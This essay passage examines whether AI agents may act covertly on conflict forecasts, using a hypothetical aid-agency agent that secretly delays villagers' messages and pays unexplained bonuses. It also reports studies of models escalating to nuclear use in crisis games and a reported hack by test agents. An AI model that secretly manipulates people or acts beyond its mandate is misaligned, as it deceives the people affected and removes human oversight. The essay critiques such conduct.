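An advantage of presumed consent is that an agency can test it. It could ask villagers in another district whether they would want an agent to hold back angry messages in a tense season. If 95% said yes, an agent serving two villages with a total of 600 adults would still be acting against the wishes of about 30 people, and it wouldn't know which ones. The agency could also ask people in the two villages afterwards, which would at least show whether its prediction had been right.

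Hypothetical consent is harder to test, because anyone who objects can be dismissed as unreasonable or badly informed. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin wrote in 1973 that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". He was criticising an argument about the justice of whole societies, but the point applies to villages too. If there are good reasons for the bonus, the agency can state them, and saying that the herders would have agreed if they had known those reasons adds nothing.

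The remaining option is advance consent. In the year-long arrangement suggested earlier, the two councils could allow small bonuses and introductions but forbid the agent to touch anyone's messages. People would then know what they were allowing without being told about the river path. But consent means less when the permission is broader. Somebody who agrees to "anything that helps to keep the peace" doesn't know what the agent will do, and neither does somebody who accepts twenty pages of terms to get a phone account. A council's vote is also weak consent for a herder who voted against it and whose trade the agent then alters.

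States sometimes consent to intervention in advance. The African Union's founding treaty of 2000 allows the Union to intervene in a member state over war crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity, and each member accepted this by joining. *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, by Buchanan and Keohane, discusses precommitment as a supplement to UN Security Council decisions. The African treaty names grave crimes that outsiders can often recognise when they occur. If states instead consented to intervention whenever a model's risk estimate passed 30%, they would give far more power to whoever controls the model.

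### How peacekeepers and mediators get consent

Organisations that specialise in intervening in conflicts treat consent as a condition of success as well as a right. UN Peacekeeping's *Principles of peacekeeping* lists the consent of the main parties first, followed by impartiality and a ban on force except in self-defence or defence of the mandate. Without consent, a mission risks becoming a party to the war. Even when the main parties consent, local groups may refuse to cooperate, particularly where those parties have little control over their followers.

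In "robust" UN peacekeeping, troops may use force on the ground to protect civilians, with the Security Council's authorisation and the consent of the host country or the main parties. Peace enforcement doesn't require the main parties' consent, but it still normally requires the Council's authorisation. So when the UN overrides consent, it normally relies on an open decision by a recognised body rather than the private judgement of whoever made the forecast. Consent is also getting harder to keep. The Pretoria-based Institute for Security Studies, in *UN peace operations review may struggle to deliver for Africa* (2026), reports reduced support for peacekeeping from host countries. The United Nations' *5 Facts about the future of UN peace operations* describes a review that calls for stronger partnerships with host countries.

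Diplomats who try to stop violence before it spreads also depend on consent. Nathan, Day and colleagues (2018), in *Capturing UN Preventive Diplomacy Success*, studied six crises, including Malawi in 2011 and Nigeria's 2015 election. They found that the parties had to accept diplomacy, the UN's involvement, and the individual envoy. In Yemen in 2011, the envoy gradually won acceptance through long consultations in the country. In Burundi in 1993, the government refused to let the UN envoy in until a major reprisal attack brought international pressure.

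Nathan and colleagues explain that consent matters so much in practice because the parties decide whether violence breaks out, and an envoy can only help them to choose differently. They also accept that one party's consent is sometimes enough, if that party then backs down by itself. But they selected six cases in which there was consent and diplomacy seemed to have worked, so we can't tell from them how often diplomacy fails without consent.

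Mediation has the strictest consent requirement, because a mediator can't impose a settlement. The United Nations' *Guidance for Effective Mediation* (2012) defines it as help that the parties receive "with their consent". Under the guidance, that consent can grow or shrink. Parties may agree at first to discuss only one issue, signal their agreement through a back channel, or withdraw it later. If only some of them agree, the mediator may start with those and try to bring in the rest.

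Professional mediators working on smaller disputes take the same view. Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 of them in the United States and the United Arab Emirates for *MedAIting with the Mediators*. All 21 said a case's suitability for mediation depends mainly on whether the parties are willing. Sixteen were interested in an AI assistant that could support a session without taking over. But Garcia Ayala and colleagues warn that such an agent would have to decide whose values come first, and that any choice will conflict with the values of someone involved, such as the mediator, a party or the paying client, which in the village case is the aid agency.

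*When Mediators Need Machines (and Vice Versa)* (Hirblinger, 2022) adds that AI-produced knowledge matters little to a peace process unless the people in it accept and use it. Hirblinger thinks it is reasonable to worry about systems that influence people from above in ways they can't see or control.

These diplomats and mediators usually begin with people who know they are in a dispute. In the six crises that Nathan and colleagues studied, large-scale violence already seemed close. Their practice doesn't show how to get consent while a conflict is latent, but the UN's step-by-step approach suggests a way. The agency could ask both councils whether they would like help planning for the dry season. If they said yes, it could bring up water and grazing, and only then the river path. The villagers could stop the conversation at any stage, and they would learn about the problem from someone who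 was already helping them with it.

### Striking before an attack

Philosophers have argued for centuries about when it is justified to act on a threat before it arrives, mostly in relation to war. Their arguments about pre-emption, and about preventive war against more distant threats, also help with smaller cases.

Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), rejects preventive war because it means killing soldiers who have so far done nothing threatening. But he thinks requiring an attack to be imminent can be too strict. He would allow a first strike against a "sufficient threat", which combines an evident intention to do harm, active preparations that make the intention dangerous, and a situation in which waiting greatly increases the risk.

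Walzer's example is the Six Day War of 1967. In May, Egypt moved its army towards Israel, expelled the UN force between them and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Its president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, said that if war came, his goal would be to destroy Israel. Israel attacked on 5 June. Walzer thinks Egypt probably did not intend to start the war. He still considers Israel's attack legitimate, partly because Egypt could keep its regular troops on the border indefinitely, while Israel could not keep its reservists mobilised for long.

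The village case fails at least the first two parts of this test, because nobody intends harm or is preparing to do any. Waiting arguably increases the risk, since the path will be harder to move once the crops are planted, but that is a reason to talk to the farmers soon.

A more accurate forecast would not necessarily remove the moral problem. In *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, McMahan imagines a five-year-old with a combination of genes that makes people more than 99% likely to become serial killers, whatever treatment they receive. McMahan thinks it might be permissible to isolate the child for life, but that doing so would wrong him. People normally lose their protection against being isolated through something they have done, and this child is only predicted to commit crimes.

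McMahan contrasts this case with a man who has worked out in his diary how he will murder you while an illness leaves you paralysed. The police won't believe you, and you can't escape. The murder is still some time away, but the man has already begun to carry out his plan, so McMahan thinks you may act first. He thinks a preventive war can be just for a similar reason, though very rarely in practice.

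These arguments concern killing and imprisonment. The village case involves a bonus for selling cattle, so the wrong is smaller. But part of McMahan's reasoning still applies. He argues that society would owe the child compensation because it had harmed him for other people's benefit. If the agent delays a farmer's message and the farmer loses a sale, the agency presumably owes him the price, but it can't pay him openly without admitting what it did.

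In *Preventive War*, Luban (2004) objects mainly to the consequences of a general rule that allows preventive war. Leaders can't estimate distant threats precisely, and reasonable people will disagree about them. Once a preventive war begins, nobody will learn whether the estimate was right. The rule would also give rivals a reason to attack each other, because each would know that the other might lawfully strike first.

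Shue (2005) develops this last point in *Preemption, Prevention and Predation*. When nearly everyone obeys a rule against striking first, waiting is usually safe, and both sides have less reason to attack because each knows the other can wait too. Without the rule, each side has to consider that the other may attack out of fear, which is a reason to attack sooner. Shue makes an exception for terrorists who want to kill whatever others do, since the rule doesn't affect their plans. Neither village fits that exception, so if each had its own agent with permission to act against the other's expected moves, the agents could cause the same escalation over prices or grazing.

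Luban accepts preventive war only against an aggressive "rogue state" that poses a grave threat. Even then, only the threatened state may act, and the danger must come from the target's deliberate actions. An aid agency's agent is a third party, and the danger to the villages comes from rainfall and planting, so Luban's limits, if they apply here, would rule out any forceful action by the agent. *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention* treats certainty as more important than imminence, but a 30% forecast would not meet that standard either.

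### Preventive force with a review afterwards

Buchanan and Keohane (2004), in *The Preventive Use of Force*, propose to allow preventive war under rules that make leaders answer for it. A state that wanted to attack would go through these steps:

1. It signs a contract with a diverse group of other states that sets the conditions.
2. It presents its evidence to the Security Council and agrees in advance to an impartial review.
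3. If the Council approves, it acts.
4. The review examines whether its claims were accurate and its force proportionate, and the state faces penalties if they were not.

States that opposed the action would face the same review, so a government could not block a necessary intervention without consequences. If the Council refused to authorize the action, the state proposing it could take its case to a coalition of democracies with similar rules. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that a powerful state could deposit money beforehand, so that it couldn't refuse to pay compensation later.

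The main practical difficulty is reviewing the decision afterwards. Inspectors can check whether a country had the weapons that its attacker described, as they did in Iraq after 2003, but they can't observe whether it would have used them. By contrast, if a government blocks an intervention and the predicted massacre follows, everyone will know. A reviewer would therefore catch wrongful inaction more reliably than wrongful action, which could push cautious governments towards war.

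*A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal* (Lee, 2005) disputes their case on moral grounds. One obvious moral difficulty is that accountability doesn't answer McMahan's objection, since a fair hearing of the attacker's case doesn't make a soldier who has threatened nobody any less innocent. Still, the proposal would be a large improvement on a secret decision, because it requires the attacker to show its evidence to people who are free to reject it. An agent that hides its forecast from everyone can't meet that requirement.

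### Secret talks and secret influence

Secrecy is common in peacemaking and often does good. In 1993, Israeli and Palestinian negotiators met in Norway while official talks in Washington were stalled. Neither the public nor many of the delegates in Washington knew about this "Oslo channel". Away from the press, the negotiators could explore concessions without seeming to betray their own side. They reached an agreement, published it and signed it in September, and Israel's parliament debated and approved it.

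The participants in Norway knew who they were talking to and why, and they could have gone home. The public's position was worse, and many Palestinians and Israelis later objected that a few people had committed them to a deal they would have refused. But they could at least read the deal and campaign against it. The herders who receive the bonus don't know that it has a purpose, so they can't campaign against that purpose.

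The UN's approach fits this distinction. The UN's *Prevention and Mediation* notes that preventive diplomacy takes place both in public and in private. The UN also advises mediators to keep the parties' confidences and to be transparent in how they manage the process. A mediator may keep the talks from the press but is not supposed to conceal from the parties that mediation is happening.

### Could the agency announce its policy?

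Immanuel Kant proposed a test for separating acceptable secrets from suspicious ones in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He argued that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if the person acting could not publicly state the principle behind it without provoking everyone's opposition. He reasoned that a plan that would fail as soon as people heard of it probably threatens them.

Of the agent's measures, the bonus for early sales passes this test and the message delay does not. Suppose the agency announced that it would pay more for animals sold before the river dropped, because it was worried about the path. Herders could still take the money, and some would be glad of the warning. If it announced that its software holds back messages that might cause trouble, people would start to suspect a held message whenever a friend was silent, and many would find another way to send messages.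 But if the agency could announce the bonus without losing much, it has little reason to hide what the bonus is for.

Kant also applied the test to preventive war. He imagined smaller states that claim a right to attack a neighbour merely because it has grown powerful. If they announced this principle, the neighbour would attack them first, so the announcement would cause the war they feared. This is close to the spiral that Shue describes.

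The test has limits, some of which Kant saw himself. Passing it doesn't prove that a policy is just, because a ruler with overwhelming power can announce almost anything. The test can also seem to condemn harmless secrets. A surprise inspection of a restaurant kitchen isn't unjust, even though it won't work if the inspector gives the date.

John Rawls's version in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) avoids this second problem because it concerns public principles, not individual acts. He asked which principles of justice people would choose if they knew everyone would be aware of them. People can know and accept, for example, that inspectors visit without notice, even without knowing the date. Rawls was writing about a society's basic institutions, but Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein applied his condition to everyday policy in *Nudge* (2008), arguing that a government should not adopt a policy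 it would be unable or unwilling to defend in public.

An agency could use the same approach by publishing a rule that lets its agent offer bonuses without explaining them at the time, as long as each one is fully explained within a year. Individual bonuses would stay secret for a while, but everyone could read and reject the rule that allows them. This is also the advance consent described earlier, provided the villagers can really say no.

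### Sidgwick's defence of secret morality

Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, thought that some actions are right only if they stay secret (*The Methods of Ethics*, 1874). Utilitarians judge an action by its effects on everyone's happiness, including the effects of the example it sets. A well-judged lie might save lives, for instance, but be wrong if people heard about it and started telling lies that did harm. Sidgwick added that this doctrine should also stay comparatively secret, since most people would apply it badly.

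Sidgwick's argument is the best philosophical support for the hidden agent. He accepted that openness is usually better and claimed only that the truth would sometimes do more harm than the deception. He recognised that his conclusion was paradoxical, but it follows naturally if only consequences matter. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended it in a 2010 article.

Bernard Williams, a critic of utilitarianism, called this outlook "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. In his view, it divides society into a small group who know the real reasons for the rules and a larger group whom they manage. He objects partly on grounds of equality, because the managed people never get to judge the reasons for what happens to them. The outlook also has a practical problem, because people who answer to nobody will find it easy to conclude that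 their own case is one of the exceptions. The officials behind the covert regime changes that O'Rourke counted presumably also believed they knew better.

Sidgwick's argument also depends on the actions staying secret, which is less likely with software. Suppose each hidden action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being discovered, independently of the others. A person who acts secretly once will probably never be found out, but an agent that does it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of at least one discovery, and after 5,000 times the chance is above 99%. One discovery could expose the whole programme. A utilitarian who runs such an agent should therefore weigh its benefits against the effects of the policy becoming public, and Sidgwick would probably have agreed.

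### What manipulation adds

An aid agency can interfere with people without manipulating them. If it closes the market on a tense day, it restricts what they can do, but they know about the closure and can protest. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz distinguished coercion, which takes away a person's options, from manipulation, which distorts how the person makes decisions. In 2019, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum emphasised that online manipulation is hidden and exploits weaknesses in how people decide.

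By these standards, the agent's three measures are not equally bad. The bonus offers herders a real benefit, and they can judge for themselves whether the price is good. But they don't know about the path, and a herder who did might prefer to keep his animals and demand that the farmers move. Introducing a farmer to a herder is similar, because each has something the other needs. The delayed message is the worst of the three because it works by misleading both people about each other. The sender believes that it has arrived, and the other person believes that nobody wrote.

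Manipulation is wrong apart from any harm the interference does, because it denies people the chance to refuse. It also keeps them from correcting the agent's mistakes. A herder who knew why he was getting a bonus could point out that his family had used another path for years, and the agent would learn that its forecast was wrong. Good intentions don't make up for this, as the reaction to the Zurich experiment on Reddit showed.

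Helping people without telling them is not always manipulation. A host who seats two quarrelsome cousins at opposite ends of a wedding table rarely tells them why, and few people would mind if they guessed. The host is part of the family, the cousins expect hosts to do such things, and they can cross the room if they want to talk. An agent that reads thousands of people's payments has no such relationship with them. It would be more like the host if the villagers had chosen it for the job and could easily avoid anything it arranged.

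### Conflicts worth having

Many social scientists and activists have argued that some conflicts do more good than harm, whereas the arguments so far treat the conflict between the villages as something to avoid. In *The Functions of Social Conflict* (1956), the sociologist Lewis Coser argued that quarrels can create new rules and show each side how strong the other is, which helps them bargain. He also thought that a society with many small, overlapping disputes is less likely to split in two, because people who oppose each other on one question are allies on another. Where people suppress their disputes, hostility can build up and break out more violently, which fits Pondy's warning about suppressed conflict in organisations.

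Coser described how conflict can help but did not say how often it does. He thought it helped most when the parties shared basic values and their institutions could adapt. Two armed groups that each deny the other's right to live in the district will gain little from a fight.

Johan Galtung, a founder of peace research, gave a reason to distrust calm. In a 1969 article he distinguished negative peace, the absence of direct violence, from positive peace, which also requires the absence of structural violence. He used that term for harm that social arrangements cause without anyone attacking anyone, as when people die of a curable disease because they are poor. A district with no killings may therefore have only negative peace.

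The livestock bonus might produce that kind of peace. It prevents a fight by persuading the herders to own fewer animals in the dry season, while the farmers keep their new fields and give up nothing. If the herders had noticed the problem during the rains, they could have objected before the farmers planted, when they had the most bargaining power. By the next year, the fields will be established. The agent never intended to take a side, but its intervention favors the farmers.

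Martin Luther King Jr. made a political argument of the same kind in his "Letter from Birmingham Jail" (1963). Local clergymen had called his protests against segregation unwise and untimely. King replied that nonviolent protest was meant to create enough tension to force a community to negotiate after it had refused. He said the protesters were merely bringing to the surface "the hidden tension that is already alive". He criticised white moderates for preferring a peace without tension to one with justice.

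An agent that acts before the parties perceive a conflict would keep the tension between them hidden. In Birmingham in 1963, it might have delayed the messages that organised the civil rights marches and treated the absence of protest as a success. The comparison is unfair to an agent designed only to help two villages share a river, but it becomes fairer as the agent becomes more powerful and the grievance more serious.

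### Preventing violence without ending the dispute

The obvious reply is that an agent should prevent the violence and leave the dispute alone. Nathan and colleagues define preventive diplomacy this way. An earlier UN definition also included preventing disputes from arising, but Nathan and colleagues focus on violence because many societies have conflicts that are neither violent nor destructive. King would not have objected to this aim, since he wanted the marches to be peaceful.

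The Liberian training programme shows that it is possible, since it made land disputes less hostile without making them less common.

It's much less clear that software could learn to do this from the data used for conflict forecasts. The example below uses invented numbers. An agent operates in a city where workers plan to march for higher wages.

| What the agent does | Chance that the march happens | Chance that someone dies |
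|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 10% |
| Delays the organisers' messages | 20% | 4% |
| Helps police and organisers agree on a route | 80% | 5% |

If developers train the agent to reduce unrest, it will delay the messages, because a peaceful march counts as unrest. This mistake is easy to make with ACLED's data, which include peaceful protests. Even if a developer left those out and used only deaths, the agent would still delay the messages, because 4% is lower than 5%. The agreed route prevents almost as many deaths and lets the workers be heard, but the agent's goal gives no value to their being heard.

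Death counts can also mislead about who is responsible for the violence. If police often fire on marchers, a model will learn that marches come before deaths, which is useful for forecasting. But the police cause the deaths, and a single risk figure doesn't show this. An agent told to lower that figure may find it easier to stop the marchers than the police. UCDP's separate category for the killing of civilians would help a developer identify the police as the cause, but only after people have died.

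Developers could reduce the problem by forbidding certain actions, such as interfering with messages or public meetings, however high the forecast risk. They could also measure more than violence, as the researchers in Liberia did when they asked residents about their disputes and whether they had resolved them. An agency could ask the same questions in the two villages, and also ask whether the settlement was fair. But a herder can't judge whether it was fair until somebody tells him that the river path was at stake.

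## Who may decide to act on a forecast

Even if the aid agency has a reliable forecast and a harmless way to act on it, somebody still has to decide whether to go ahead. The agent could decide within seconds, but so could every other agent with similar data, and letting each of them decide alone isn't safe, even when they all have good intentions.

### The unilateralist's curse

The phone company, a bank, the district government and a few charities could each run an agent on data from the two villages. Several of them might notice the problem with the river path, and any of them could intervene alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that if each actor in such a group follows its own judgement, the group will intervene more often than it should, even if everyone in it wants only the common good.

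Suppose that an intervention would do more harm than good, and that each of ten independent actors has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it good. The chance that all ten get it right is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so the chance that at least one of them acts is 65%. This can happen even though nobody is reckless, because the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from a similar problem at auctions, where the winner may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

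The same calculation applies to vetoes. If each of ten actors has a veto and a 10% chance of wrongly judging a good intervention harmful, the chance that at least one of them blocks it is 65%. The table shows what happens between these extremes.

| Approvals needed, out of ten | Chance that a harmful act goes ahead | Chance that a good act is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | Almost zero |
| 2 | 26% | Almost zero |
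| 3 | 7% | Almost zero |
| 6 | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| 10 | Almost zero | 65% |

Requiring even two or three approvals removes most of the danger, but requiring all ten lets any one party block an intervention. A single veto ended the UN mission in Macedonia in 1999, whether or not the country still needed it.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which an actor who could go ahead alone gives weight to what the others think. The actors can discuss the evidence, vote, or let one body decide for all of them. An actor who can't reach the others can still learn from their inaction. For example, an actor might judge an intervention to be good, then find out that nine equally capable actors examined the same data and did nothing. If each actor independently misjudges an intervention 10% of the time, the chance that all nine would do nothing is one in a billion if the intervention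 is good and 39% if it is harmful. The lone actor should conclude that it has probably made a mistake.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that actors who allow for their own fallibility can avoid much of the unilateralist's curse, which people often treat as a flaw in any group whose members can act alone. That is right, but to make this allowance correctly, an actor must know whether the others have examined the same evidence. In the village case, perhaps nobody else has compared the planting plans with the herders' route. Their silence would then not be evidence either way, and the agent would have to ask them.

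### Ten copies of one model

The agency might try to get ten opinions by running its agent ten times, but this helps only with errors that differ between runs. If all ten copies make exactly the same mistakes, a vote among them is useless, because whenever one is wrong, all ten are. This is true even though the chance that at least one copy approves a harmful act is then only 10%, compared with 65% if their errors were independent.

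Real copies would share some errors but not all. Suppose a misleading pattern in the training data fools all ten copies in 8% of cases, and the rest of their errors are independent, so that each copy is still wrong 10% of the time. A majority vote would be wrong in about 8% of cases, compared with 0.01% for ten independent actors. Seeing ten votes in favour would make the agency much more confident than it should be.

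A second model from a different company is only a limited check on a forecast, because both models can make the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that, on one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A person who knows the herders may be a better check than a second model, because the person's mistakes have different causes.

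Shared errors also matter when copies of an agent work in different places. If the same agent serves 1,000 districts and misreads a certain kind of bank transfer as a sign of trouble, it will repeat the mistake in all of them, perhaps in the same week. A thousand local officials would make more varied mistakes, and some would notice their colleagues' errors.

Running many copies of an AI system does not guarantee that some will restrain the others. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) mentions a hack in July 2026 by hundreds of OpenAI's test agents. The agents may have influenced one another, so the hack is not clear evidence of shared errors. Even so, an agency that had relied on hundreds of copies to stop each other would have seen that safeguard fail.

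### When waiting costs lives

One objection to consulting others is that people may die in the meantime. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further, arguing that acting without society's consent has mostly been beneficial. It points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. Many discoveries and reforms began with people whose contemporaries wanted to stop them.

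History is a biased sample of dissidents, since people remember the ones who turned out to be right. Most of those dissidents also acted openly. Opponents can respond to a scientist who publishes an unwelcome result, but not to an agent that secretly delays messages. The historical record therefore supports speaking out alone more than it supports intervening alone in secret.

Delay can still do harm, and a simple invented example shows when that harm justifies acting without consulting others. Suppose an intervention is equally likely to be good or harmful, and would save ten people if good and kill ten if harmful. An actor with a 10% error rate judges it good. Acting at once would save eight lives on average. Consulting nine others would remove nearly all the remaining doubt and raise the average to about nine, but the answer might come too late. If the chance of that is above about 11%,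 acting at once is better.

If all ten actors follow the same policy of acting as soon as they judge the intervention good, harmful interventions go ahead 65% of the time, and the policy saves fewer than two lives on average. Waiting for a majority is then better unless the chance of being too late is above 65%. An actor that considers only its own accuracy will therefore be far too quick to act if others are also ready to act.

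Acting alone is easiest to justify if the danger will arrive before anyone else can respond, the step is easy to undo, a mistake would do little harm, and few others are able to act. Someone who pulls a child out of the road meets all these conditions. The agent in the village case has six months' notice, so it does not meet the first condition.

### What developers tell their models to do

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published documents on how their models should behave. Both documents contain rules that would restrict the agent, though neither mentions herders or early warning.

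Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, published in January 2026, generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules, except where mistakes would be especially serious or where Anthropic thinks individual judgement may not be robust enough. Anthropic says Claude should basically never lie to anyone it interacts with or deliberately create a false impression, even with technically true statements. Claude may appeal to people's self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and it should not influence them in ways that bypass their reason. Anthropic adds that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong.

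The delayed message would fail this test, since it leaves both people with a false belief. The livestock bonus is harder to judge, because the offer is genuine and declining to give a reason is not lying. But if the agency could not comfortably tell the herders what the bonus was for, Anthropic's test would count against the bonus.

Anthropic also tells Claude not to take high-stakes actions on its own if the people it works for have forbidden them, or would if asked. Anthropic's reasons are that Claude often can't verify what it is told or see the wider context, and that all copies of a model share the same weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), so their choices are highly correlated and consistent mistakes compound. If Claude disagrees with an instruction, it can raise concerns, propose an alternative or refuse. *Open Problems With Claude’s Constitution* quotes the phrase "transparent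 conscientious objector" for this stance. Claude may keep its reasons to itself, but it should not pretend to help while secretly doing less.

OpenAI relies more on a ranking of instructions. Its *Model Spec* (2025) puts the company's fixed rules first, then its adjustable rules, then instructions from the developer of an application, then those from the user. If two fixed rules conflict, the model should default to doing nothing. OpenAI also commits not to let anyone use its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. Its *Model Release Notes* describe an August 2026 update, which dealt mainly with teenagers, false premises and honesty about a model's abilities, and mention no change to these commitments.

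OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal and "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". Under this rule, an agent that noticed the river path while processing payments should tell the aid agency rather than start a peace programme.

The two companies reach nearly the same answer in different ways, and each way has a weakness. OpenAI's ranking of instructions relies on the people at the top of it being trustworthy. If the aid agency itself orders a covert campaign, the ban on manipulation helps only if the model identifies the order as manipulation. OpenAI's ordinary default against misleading users is weaker than that ban, because a developer can override it, for example to have the model play a character. Anthropic's approach depends on Claude's judgement about what counts as a false impression, and that judgement could be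 wrong in thousands of conversations at once.

These documents also describe how models are intended to behave, and OpenAI acknowledges that the models in its products don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec. Anyone can also run a freely available model from another developer without adopting either set of rules.

### Two bans in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Two of the bans are relevant to acting on a forecast, but both are much narrower than their subjects suggest.

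Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if three conditions are met. The technique must aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to somebody.

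If the two villages were in the EU, the last condition, significant harm, would probably protect the agent. A herder who sells a few cattle early at a good price has not suffered significant harm, even if he would have kept them had he known about the path. Delaying a message about a late payment would seldom cause significant harm either. A company could therefore deceive people for what it considers their own good without breaking this ban, although it might break privacy or communications laws. The ban would apply more clearly if the deception made a fight more likely.

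Article 5(1)(d) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction relies solely on profiling the person or assessing their personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. The ban concerns individuals, so it does not cover most forecasts about places, such as a forecast that two villages have a 30% risk of fighting. It could cover a list of likely gunmen, like the one in Chicago, if the list were based solely on automated profiling, but it would not cover a list of likely victims.

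The Act also exempts AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A system that predicted a coup in a neighbouring country for a defence ministry could fall outside both bans, though its mistakes might do far more damage than the agent could do to the villages.

### How models behave in simulated crises

Several studies have examined what language models do when they have the power to decide in a crisis. An early one, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), put five models in charge of eight imaginary countries. The models, from the now long outdated GPT-4 generation, all tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

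Later work suggests that the tendency varies a great deal between models. For the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 400 scenarios written by experts and asked them to choose between responses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o recommended escalation less often than some others, such as Qwen2 72B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models also tended to give more forceful advice to the United States and Britain than to China and Russia. An agent might also treat herders and farmers differently, and testers could check for this by swapping the two groups in otherwise identical cases.

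In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played opposing leaders in 21 nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The models reasoned in detail about what their opponents believed and sometimes signalled one intention while planning something else. None chose to give way, although they sometimes reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games and much more aggressive in games with a deadline.

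These results don't mean that an AI agent would start a war between two villages. The models were playing rival leaders in a game where losing does no real harm and escalation is one of the listed moves. An agent instructed to keep the peace has a different goal. Payne had no human players for comparison, and people in war games also use weapons they might never use in reality.

The deadline's effect is probably the most useful finding. A developer who tests an agent only in calm situations without a deadline could approve one that acts very differently when told that fighting will begin on Friday. Early warning regularly creates this pressure because forecasts come with dates.

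### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, the leaders of the largest AI companies began to argue publicly about this question. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will hand authority to superintelligent AI (systems far more capable than any person), and in many cases should. They reason that once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters better than people can, refusing to let it do so is irrational or even unethical, just as people should drive less if self-driving cars prove safer.

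Others in the industry reject this. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). Ball (2026) works for OpenAI but wrote *The Silent Consensus* in a personal capacity. In the lecture on which he based the essay, he argued that many people in AI accept a handover because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, supports limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

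Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denies the view that critics attribute to him. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports his view that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He would not hand governing to AI, but he thinks more autonomy is often desirable, and will save lives, in tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, sided with him on that point. Axios, which published the original report, stands by it.

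All these companies sell increasingly autonomous products and promise human control, so their official positions are closer than the argument suggests. They disagree about when carrying out a task becomes governing, and preventing conflict is a difficult case. Amodei said in February 2026 that people will want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". Stopping a fight seems to qualify because it could save lives, but the agent in the village case also decides, in effect, whether the herders keep their animals or the farmers keep their new fields. Village councils exist to make such choices between competing interests.

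The comparison with driving is also weak in another way. Researchers can count crashes per kilometre for human and automated drivers, and passengers know who is driving, but no one has comparable figures for an agent that prevents fights. At the rate of clashes in the Liberian survey, getting them would require a trial with nearly 8,000 pairs of villages. Supporters say AI should be shown to be better than people before it takes over this decision, and they have not yet shown that.

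On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails he wants the G20, a group of major economies, to adopt in a "Manchester Compact". People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems.

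A general promise of human control doesn't specify how much control is enough. An official who has to approve 1,000 alerts in an eight-hour day has less than 30 seconds for each. The AI agent is then in effect making the decisions, even though the official is formally in charge.

### What an AI system should do with a worrying forecast

An agent can be useful without having the final decision. When its estimate passes a level that people have set in advance, it could follow these steps:

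1. State the probability, what exactly it refers to, and by when. Give the evidence, the main reasons for doubt, and the accuracy of similar forecasts in the past.
2. Tell a named person who has the authority to respond, or tell the parties themselves. If some recipients might misuse the warning, the agency should have listed them beforehand.
3. Offer several options, including doing nothing, with the likely cost and harm of each.
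4. Act only within a mandate that the people affected, or their representatives, have already approved. If nobody answers, stay within it.
5. Record the forecast, the decision and every action, and deposit the record with an independent party before the outcome is known.
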